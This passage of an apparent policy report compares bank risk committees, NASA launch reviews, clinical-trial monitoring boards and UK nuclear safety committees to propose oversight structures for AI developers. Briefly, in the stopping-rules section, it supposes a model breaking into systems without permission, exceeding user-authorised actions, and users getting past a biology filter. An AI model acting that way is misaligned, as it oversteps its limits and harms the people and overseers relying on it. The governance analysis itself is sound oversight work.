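A bank's caution may lead it both to lend carefully and to hire a powerful risk officer. Its losses would then be low because of its caution rather than the officer. A bank in a risky business might also hire a powerful officer because it needs one, and the risk of the business would then hide some of the officer's effect.

Russia's default in 1998 caused heavy losses at some American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks learned from the experience by strengthening their risk functions. The banks with the highest tail risk that year did not strengthen theirs more than others did, and they had weaker risk functions than their peers over the following decade. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its risk-taking and its risk function.

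Comparing each bank with its own past removes the influence of a fixed attitude to risk, and the link with lower risk remained in that comparison. The method doesn't account for changes in attitude, such as when a bank cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer in the same month after a scare. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests for this and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole link, but accepted that both explanations probably applied and were very hard to separate.

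### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act came close to an experiment because it forced banks that had not wanted a risk committee and a chief risk officer to have them. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared these banks with covered banks that already complied in 2010. If committees and officers reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create them. The researchers also compared banks just above the law's size threshold with those just below it, which are exempt but otherwise similar in most respects.

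A study of bank risk committees and chief risk officers found no sign that either reduced risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of a later version with data up to 2018, reports 120 variants of the test. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them and rose significantly in 14%, while the other 83% showed no significant effect.

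The 2019 version found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the Act passed. But the Act also contained stress tests and limits on trading, and risk fell no more at the banks that had to add a committee or an officer.

Other research reviewed by Balasubramanyan and colleagues is even more discouraging. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that hired a chief risk officer later used more derivatives, contracts that can multiply gains and losses. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. Hines and Peters concluded that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

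These findings conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's less than they seem. The researchers could observe whether a bank had an officer with "risk" in the title, but could not tell whether that person had the right experience or actually reported to the committee. A bank could satisfy the law with a weak officer and a committee that met four times a year. The study therefore tests the legal minimum at banks that previously lacked a risk officer or committee, and that minimum seems to achieve very little.

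The most recent large study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), also found that risk did not fall at banks that adopted a committee because of the Act. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when its members knew more about risk. Stulz (2021), in a paper of the same title, pointed out that most banks covered by the Act already had a committee, so those forced to adopt one had seen less need for it, and some of them may have been right.

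The researchers also interviewed chairs of these committees, who described real monitoring rather than rubber-stamping. But the tasks that regulators require limit how much monitoring the committees can do. Legislators who want to copy Regulation YY for AI developers should probably keep the list of compulsory agenda items short.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that lent to technology companies and had more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The following month, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure and its own part in it. The bank's chief risk officer had stopped doing the job in April 2022 and a successor started only in January 2023, which left the post empty for about eight months while interest rates rose steeply.

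Higher interest rates reduce the value of existing bonds, and Silicon Valley Bank had invested a large share of its deposits in long-term ones. When it sold some at a loss, its depositors panicked and withdrew $42 billion in a day.

Most of the damage predated the vacancy. The bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, and it had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which lowered its measured risk without making it any safer. A strong risk officer should have opposed that change, but the bank's risk officer was leaving at the time.

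Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. It could easily have required the bank's risk committee to name an acting officer within days. An AI developer that relies on a single officer's approval has even more reason to name a deputy, because a vacancy just before a launch could leave nobody with the authority to object.

The Federal Reserve concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's management had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management to account. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had criticised the board, the risk function and internal audit in May 2022, but then failed to make the bank fix the problems quickly enough. The bank had a board committee, outside supervisors and, for most of the relevant years, a risk officer, and all of them had access to at least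 some of the warning signs.

### HBOS

A risk officer who objects can lose their job. Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned in 2004 that the bank's sales culture had got out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him later that year. According to Moore, the executive who then took charge of risk came from sales and had never worked in risk management.

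HBOS came close to collapse in 2008, and Lloyds took it over with the help of a government rescue. Moore's account became public in February 2009 through evidence to a House of Commons committee. Crosby, who had become deputy chair of Britain's financial regulator, denied the allegations but resigned from that post within days.

Keeping Moore probably would not have saved HBOS. His concerns were mostly about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while the heaviest losses came from lending to companies. The accounting firm KPMG had also examined his claims for HBOS and rejected them, though it was the bank's auditor and so not an ideal judge. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the failure in 2013, nevertheless found that the risk function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure this weakness,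 and dismissing Moore would not have fixed it.

The Basel rule on dismissal might not have helped Moore, because it protects the chief risk officer and Moore worked a level below the top. An AI developer that wants to hear bad news would have to extend the protection to the heads of its testing teams, who are more likely to discover a problem.

### What carries over to AI developers

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should adopt established risk governance instead of reinventing it. The main example is internal audit, the third line of the three lines model. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if its staff can recognise bad practices. Schuett claims this is an obvious first step, even if it isn't enough.

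Evidence from banks suggests that an AI developer should not expect much from merely setting up a committee and appointing a risk officer to comply with a law or code. Status, expertise and direct reporting to the board look more promising, although the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests.

Banks' personnel rules are the easiest for AI developers to adopt, because they don't depend on anything specific to finance. An AI developer could let its board committee approve the risk officer's appointment, pay and dismissal, and give the officer private meetings with directors. It could also promise to announce the officer's removal. When OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026, outsiders learned about the accompanying reorganisation from press reports.

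Banks' rules on risk limits are harder for AI developers to copy. A bank has records of past losses, so its board can decide how much it is willing to lose, and the chief risk officer can compare that figure with the bank's position every day. AI developers have no such records for the disasters they worry about most.

Banks also have capital, money from their owners that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders suffer. The Basel Committee defines a bank's capacity for risk partly by how much capital it has. A bank can therefore survive a moderate mistake by its risk committee. An AI developer can set money aside for lawsuits, but no reserve can absorb the harm from an epidemic that its model helped someone start. This difference is a reason for AI developers to be more cautious than banks, and perhaps to give their committees stronger powers than a bank's committee has.

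The bank studies are of limited use to an AI developer because most of them measure risk by movements in a bank's own share price, so they show whether the risk function protected shareholders. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mainly on people who own no shares in the developer, and a committee could protect the company very well while doing little for them.

Timing is a more practical obstacle. A bank's exposures build up over months, so a committee that meets quarterly has a reasonable chance of noticing them. OpenAI went from its alarm over Astra to the model's release in four weeks, a period that could easily fall between two quarterly meetings. A committee at an AI developer therefore needs a rule for when to call extra meetings as well as a regular schedule.

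Large banks have government supervisors who monitor them all year, can read the minutes and can order changes. Several of the Basel rules rely on these supervisors, including the duty to explain a risk officer's departure. Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company, but these evaluators are there by agreement and cannot order changes. Supervisors may use their power too late, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. Still, a bank that dismisses its risk officer should expect to have to explain the decision to a supervisor it cannot remove, whereas a developer's chief executive may have to explain it only to the board.

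## Review boards in spaceflight, clinical trials and nuclear power

Space agencies, drug companies and nuclear operators decide on one launch, trial or plant change at a time, often against a deadline. Their review boards are therefore a closer match for a committee deciding whether to release a model than a bank's risk committee, which monitors exposures that build up over months.

### How NASA cleared a shuttle for launch

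Before each space shuttle flight, NASA collected evidence of readiness through four levels of management, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. NASA's project managers at Level III reviewed those certificates, and the shuttle programme manager at Level II then received a certification for every element of the shuttle. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters chaired the Level I Flight Readiness Review. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met the day before launch to deal with open work and new problems.

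In principle, each level had to show that its hardware was ready, so a doubt counted against flying.

### The Challenger teleconference

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas. From December 1982 NASA listed these seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a flight on which hot gas had eroded a seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The managers at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

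On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to fly, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

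NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled". Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. The data also did not fit the engineers' case neatly, since hot gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F as well. When asked to quantify the concern, Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who pressed the case hardest, did not have the data to do so.

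Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said the company had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision, and at about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching. NASA's shuttle project manager at Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

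Hardy had also said during the call that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to an approval right that evening, but gave it up. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Lund gave another reason in his testimony. Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it couldn't.

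Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them had held even on the fatal flight, so such a proof would have been wrong. The engineers had good grounds for doubt, which should have been enough to stop a launch under NASA's normal rule but carried little weight once the rule was reversed and they had to prove the launch unsafe.

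The objection also went no higher than Level III. Around 11:30 pm Mulloy and his manager telephoned the Level II programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched had he known about the objection.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

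In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests. One manager had said that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. To get them, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures. Shuttle managers called off the requests, and nobody photographed the wing. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. The board found that managers had again made engineers prove that a situation was unsafe.

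NASA had set up a headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the office made little difference because its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff elsewhere were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that safety staff needed the authority to halt a launch.

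The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Two of these powers would have mattered in 1986. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and the booster project could not have decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly, a decision that kept the erosion out of reports to Level II. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

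NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe as implementing the board's recommendation. The authorities also run a formal dissent procedure. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), anyone who thinks a decision is against the agency's interests, and important enough for higher review, can take the disagreement up level by level to the Administrator, who heads NASA. An earlier version, in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required a sound rationale and ruled out objections of the kind "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it". Someone more senior decides on the dissent and may reject it.

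Later leaders can also weaken such a system. In July 2025, NASA employees wrote a public letter raising concerns about suggested changes to the Technical Authority, WTTW News reported in *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025).

### Two no-go votes on STS-121

The best public example of recorded dissent came three years after the Columbia accident. In June 2006, NASA held a two-day readiness review for STS-121, a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The concern was again foam, this time 37 pieces called ice/frost ramps on the outside of the fuel tank, each weighing about a pound and a half. Engineers had tried a redesign, but it did worse than the old design in wind tunnel tests.

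Of the roughly 20 senior officials who voted at the end, only the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted no-go (Kestenbaum, 2006). The programme manager, Wayne Hale, favoured flying but had rated the ramps so high on the risk chart that he could not accept the risk alone, so NASA's leadership had to decide. Harwood (2006) noted in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had flown before with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

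The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch and gave his reasons the same day in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). These ramps had never caused the loss of a shuttle in 114 flights. If foam hit Discovery, it would endanger the return to Earth rather than the ascent, so the crew could stay on the space station until a second shuttle fetched them. NASA also had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. Griffin denied that he was risking the crew but accepted that he was risking the programme, which he would not wish to continue after another major accident.

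Scolese and O'Connor both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on NASA's flight certificate and wrote their own notes instead. Harwood (2006) reproduced the notes in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. Scolese's began "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". Both men added that they did not intend to appeal. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, they said the launch was acceptable because the crew would have a refuge.

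Discovery flew on 4 July and came back safely. One safe flight is weak evidence about who was right, because even the dissenters thought a disaster was unlikely on any single flight.

Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person making the decision, in the objectors' own words, and he had to answer it in public. Writing it down also made the disagreement more precise by separating the danger to the vehicle, on which the two men and Griffin differed, from the danger to the crew, on which they largely agreed. But a no-go vote is confusing when the people who cast it then decline to object. One reporter at the briefing asked Griffin to explain it in terms a next-door neighbour could understand.

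Griffin also defended limiting safety officials to an advisory role. "Advisors advise", as he put it, and if every launch needed unanimous agreement, NASA would not need an Administrator.

### Putting the burden of proof on the launch team

To adopt NASA's normal rule, an AI developer would have to write down what its tests cover and treat anything outside that range as not ready. It could follow the pattern of Lund's original recommendation, which rested on the lack of experience below 53°F and did not claim that the seals would fail at 26°F. For example, a company that had tested a model only on tasks of up to four hours without internet access could not release it for week-long tasks with internet access until it had tested those too.

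An AI developer would also have to take the power to grant exceptions away from the people who want the launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's safety policy and is also its chief science officer. Those two roles would be hard to reconcile with the Columbia board's demand that whoever grants waivers have no responsibility for the schedule.

OpenAI was right in August 2026 to treat Astra as possibly having reached the Critical threshold because it could not rule this out. It is harder to apply the same standard to the safeguards a few weeks later, when a launch date is approaching.

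A strict rule only requires the launch team to show that the model is within limits the company has already accepted. Nobody can prove a model safe, so requiring proof would block every release, including useful ones. Mulloy raised a similar objection to strict review in 1986. His complaint deserves more sympathy than it usually gets, because a reviewer who can invent a new requirement on the last evening can stop any launch. The company can prevent this by agreeing on the limits well before the launch.

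Recorded dissent would be easier to adopt. Each member of the executive review group could write "go" or "no-go" on the release decision, with reasons and a signature, and the company could send the page to its board committee before launch. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not show whether anyone disagreed. Company lawyers would resist, because a signed "no-go" would be strong evidence against the company in a lawsuit if the model later caused harm. However, an executive who knows about a signed objection has a strong reason to find a good answer to it before going ahead.

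Some people would also write "no-go" simply to protect themselves. NASA's requirement of a sound rationale limits this, though it can't prevent it.

### How a data monitoring committee works

Clinical trials have a well-developed method for agreeing on limits in advance. A typical drug trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment. Somebody has to watch for harm during the trial, but if the drug company saw the interim results, it might change the trial to fit them or stop when they happened to look favorable.

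Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts who see the results for each treatment group while the company and the doctors do not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out how these committees should work in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

The company running a clinical trial, called the sponsor, appoints the members of the trial's data monitoring committee. They normally include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and the sponsor should exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest. A written charter sets the timetable, the form of the reports and the statistical rules before the committee looks at any results. A statistician, preferably one with no other role in the trial, prepares an interim report for each meeting. The sponsor may attend an open session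 on matters such as recruitment, then leaves while the members discuss the results by treatment group. The members recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

The committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the decision. But a sponsor that rejected advice to stop would find it hard to defend, to the FDA or a court, giving patients a treatment that its own chosen experts thought too dangerous.

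### A stopping boundary in numbers

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers measure the strength of a result with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. With one analysis at the end and a threshold of 0.05, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If the committee applies the same threshold at five equally spaced analyses, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

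The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used rule for stopping clinical trials early in 1979. A committee that follows it requires very strong evidence at first and less as data accumulate, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, and its designers expect 500 deaths, with a review of the data after every 100. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to fall in either group. After *n* deaths, the gap between the groups will typically be around √*n*, its standard deviation. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the trial stops at review *k* of five if the gap is at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard deviations. Since *n* is 100*k*, the two *k*s cancel and the required gap is 2.04 × √500, or about 46 deaths, at every review.

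| Look | Deaths so far | Split that would stop the trial | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73 to 27 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 200 | 123 to 77 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 300 | 173 to 127 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 400 | 223 to 177 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 500 | 273 to 227 | 0.041 |

A gap of 46 deaths between the groups is extraordinary among 100 deaths and only fairly unusual among 500. Committees often use a rule like this for benefit and a less demanding one for harm, because continuing to give patients a dangerous drug is worse than abandoning a good one too early. They also treat the boundary as a guide, so members can recommend stopping the trial because of a side effect the rule doesn't cover.

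### The end of torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Pfizer tested it in a trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% more HDL than at the start and 25% less LDL, the harmful kind.

On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's leaders told investors that they expected to apply for approval of the drug torcetrapib in 2007. Two days later, the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer halted the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

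The gap was 31 among 133 deaths, or about 2.7 standard deviations. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time. That gap would not have met the 46-death rule in the example above, which shows why a committee needs a separate, looser limit for harm. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter and colleagues (2007) reported a final count of 93 deaths on the drug and 59 without it, and a 58% higher risk of death on the drug.

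In December 2006, a company that had just promised investors a product was badly placed to decide how many extra deaths were too many. It did not have to work that out from scratch, because outside experts had been monitoring deaths all along, regardless of the cholesterol results.

### Stopping rules for a model release

A developer could borrow this method for a staged release. Before giving the first customers access, it would write down the limits that would make it pause or withdraw the model. One limit might be a number of confirmed cases in which the model broke into a system without permission. Another might be a rate at which users get past the biology filter. A group outside the product team would receive these figures on fixed dates, and loosening a limit after the release had begun would require the board committee's agreement.

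This would have helped OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, for which it had no safeguard standard ready. Staff who worried that the model exceeded what users had authorised could also have argued their case more easily if the company had already agreed how much of this behaviour was acceptable.

The worst AI harms don't occur one at a time like deaths in a clinical trial, and a company should not wait for repeated epidemics before concluding that its model helps people start them. Stopping rules are therefore better suited to frequent events that give early warning, such as failed safeguards and unauthorised actions. The committee has to judge the risk of rare disasters by other means. Even a good early-warning measure can mislead. The drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol levels, but more of the patients taking it died. Similarly, a model could pass more refusal tests while becoming more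 useful to a skilled attacker.

AI developers also lack a clinical trial's comparison group, though they could create one for some risks. A company can give a random half of its customers the new model and leave the rest on the old one for a few weeks, then compare how often each model exceeds its permissions. This would not work for a dangerous user who opens a second account to get the new model.

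Stopping rules would also have to do their work before a developer publishes a model's weights, since it cannot recall them.

### Licence condition 13

Nuclear operators in Britain may reject their safety committee's advice, but they must explain why to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 13 of the standard site licence sets out this duty, and ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) prints the full text.

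Each operator must set up a nuclear safety committee, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must approve its terms of reference. The committee has at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's business. A meeting needs five members present, including an independent one. The operator sends ONR every member's qualifications and experience, and must remove a member if ONR does not agree to the appointment.

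Suppose an operator wants to alter a reactor's cooling system. The licence counts any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases as a modification, and ONR expects the most safety-significant modifications to go to the committee. The operator presents its case at a formal meeting and must send ONR a full record of the discussion within 14 days. If the committee advises that the case is inadequate and the operator intends to go ahead anyway, the operator must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This duty begins when the operator intends to reject the advice, so ONR has a chance to intervene before the work starts.

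ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* says that the committee should not have an approval right, and that operators should not ask it to agree to, endorse or approve anything, since this could undermine its advisory role. The operator therefore stays fully responsible for safety and the committee is free to criticise, which is similar to the reasoning against giving a risk officer a veto.

ONR counts a committee's comment as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or break the licence conditions. The operator can disregard lesser points without telling ONR. If management rejects advice, it must tell ONR, record its reasons in its own minutes and give those reasons to the committee's chair.

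ONR's test of independence is stricter than anything AI developers use. Committee members are not independent if they benefit from the operator in any way other than their committee fees, which excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are directors of the company, so neither would qualify. On OpenAI's committee, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano might qualify, because they sit on the nonprofit's board and only observe the company's. The comparison is a little unfair, since a board committee has legal authority that an outside adviser lacks, but it suggests an AI developer could use both.

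### Reporting rejected advice at an AI developer

Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have to notify a regulator whenever its chief executive intended to release a model that the Safety Advisory Group considered insufficiently safeguarded. OpenAI now has to document its reasoning, but no rule requires it to notify a regulator of the disagreement before launch.

A developer could start by voluntarily promising to notify the European AI Office before launch, without waiting for the model report that the European Code requires. New York's new AI office might be able to require such notice through its rule-making power.

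A duty to report rejected advice would give management an incentive to keep concerns from being classed as advice. A chief executive could ask the review group to call a serious concern a "point for consideration", or members might soften their wording to avoid causing trouble with the regulator. ONR can catch some of this because it receives the full record of every meeting. An AI regulator that received only the notices of rejection would not know which ones were missing, so developers should also have to hand over the minutes.

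Developers would also object that the procedure is too slow for their industry. In urgent cases, Condition 13 lets an operator consult whichever members it can reach and hold a proper meeting later. ONR accepts this only for genuine safety emergencies, not for commercial convenience. An AI developer could use the same exception to quickly release a fix for a dangerous flaw, but not to match a rival's launch.

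A more serious difficulty is that the regulator may not be able to act on the notice. ONR has inspectors who can judge a safety case, and it can direct an operator to shut down a plant. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but cannot delay a release because the company's advisers opposed it. A notice to an office without technical staff or the power to delay a release would still create a record, and a chief executive might hesitate to sign it. But it would not give anyone outside the company a way to act on the warning before the model was released.

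## How the committee gets information it can trust

Part-time directors know mostly what management chooses to show them. Three former OpenAI directors described how little that could be when they testified in spring 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Shivon Zilis recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Tasha McCauley testified that Altman was not open enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to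 work. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman in 2023 and then lost their seats, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI denied Musk's claims and called the suit an attempt to harm a competitor. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so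 the verdict did not settle what the board had been told.

Still, the accounts of the launch match, so the basic fact is hard to doubt. The motive is less clear, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and management may have thought it too minor to raise with the board.

In 2022, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, which they used a year later, but they could not question a launch they hadn't heard about. To avoid this problem, a committee can hire its own staff, use internal auditors, bring in outside reviewers or hear from employees directly. For a release decision, the information is much more useful if it arrives before the launch.

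### Staff, budget and counsel

Suppose a committee receives a forty-page summary on Monday for a launch on Thursday. An analyst who works for the committee could have spent the previous month attending the review group's meetings and reading a sample of the test transcripts. If the summary left out the worst test result, the analyst could tell the directors that evening. This remedy is fast enough for a launch schedule because the analyst sees the evidence as it comes in.

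Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no publicly known staff of this kind, although the nonprofit has hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own in September 2026. OpenAI may have assigned people without announcing it, and the critics want it to publish figures for the committee's money, staff and access to the company's technology. Access matters because an analyst who can't run the model can only read what other people have written about it.

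Kolter testified that the committee has often asked for more data. But directors can ask only about gaps they have noticed, and finding gaps in a test report is slow work, especially for people who have other jobs.

It also matters who employs the analysts. If OpenAI lends them to the committee under its agreements with the attorneys general, an analyst may go back to working for a manager whose launch they criticised. The nonprofit holds a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so it could surely afford to employ a few analysts itself.

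A committee needs its own lawyer mainly for questions about its own power, such as whether its approval right covers every stage when management plans to release a model in three stages. The company's general counsel has to work with the chief executive every day, which makes it hard to give the committee an answer the chief executive won't like. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel. The committee also needs its own budget, so that it doesn't have to ask management to pay when it wants an outside laboratory to repeat a test.

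Relying on staff analysts has risks too. Analysts who work with the product teams every day may come to share their optimism, or hope for a better-paid job with them. Managers can have the important discussion before the meeting the analyst attends. The directors may also start deferring to their analysts as they once deferred to management, though they would at least hear two versions of the evidence.

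### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean the third line of the three lines model. This is a permanent team that is independent of senior management and usually reports to the board's audit committee. People often use the term more broadly, for any check a company carries out on itself.

Schuett's argument starts from the difficulty of governing advanced AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and a released model can spread quickly and is hard to keep from causing harm. Since nobody can measure the risk with much confidence, a developer depends heavily on its procedures for finding and reducing it. Schuett thinks AI developers do not seem to follow best practice in this. The managers who run a procedure may be the last to notice that it has stopped working, and directors cannot see the failure from their position. Auditors could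 find the weak procedures, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact point for whistleblowers.

Auditors might take twenty claims from the paper the directors read before the last launch and trace each one back to the test logs. If the paper reported that a filter blocked 99% of dangerous questions, they would check how many questions the testers had used and whether anyone had dropped the failed runs. They can do this without knowing any biology, but they can't tell whether the questions were hard enough, so an easy test would pass the audit if it was well documented.

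Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and lower perceived risk. This evidence deserves some caution because it comes from ordinary companies, where auditors can compare a claim with an invoice. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, and perceived risk can fall without any change in the real risk.

The most serious drawback that Schuett concedes may at present be the shortage of auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Few auditors understand model testing, and the people who test models rarely want to become auditors. A company could put the two in the same team. Audits would also take up the time of the few testers whom everyone else needs before a launch, and managers could capture the auditors by controlling their careers. These drawbacks don't justify having no auditors, but because of them, audits would probably find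 mostly missing paperwork in the first few years.

Audits usually come too late to affect the launch they examine. A team that works through an annual plan might discover in October that the paper for an April launch was misleading. This helps with the next launch, because the committee learns which managers' summaries to trust. A developer could get more out of its auditors by having them check the evidence for each major release before the directors see it, though the auditors would then face the same launch deadline as everyone else.

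OpenAI would also have to decide who receives the findings. Its agreements require the company's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, and auditors would normally report to that committee. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit, so it would need its own right to see the reports.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to regularly review how it applies the policy and to pay a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The third-party check does not cover whether the decisions were right. The policy does not require Anthropic to send either review to the board, though such a requirement would be easy to add.

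### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also invites outsiders to judge the substance of its Risk Reports. It must get a full external review only if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the public version omits so much that readers can't assess the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any other time and must approve the reviewers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thezvi thought it should request one next time.

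The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewers see nearly everything, and they publish their view of the evidence, the reasoning and Anthropic's redactions.

The timetable limits how useful the external review is to the directors. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for comments within 30 days, so the directors may wait more than five weeks for them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report before the directors receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the directors' own review, and may later require this.

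An early review shows how useful that change would be. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such AI was very low. Its case relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results.

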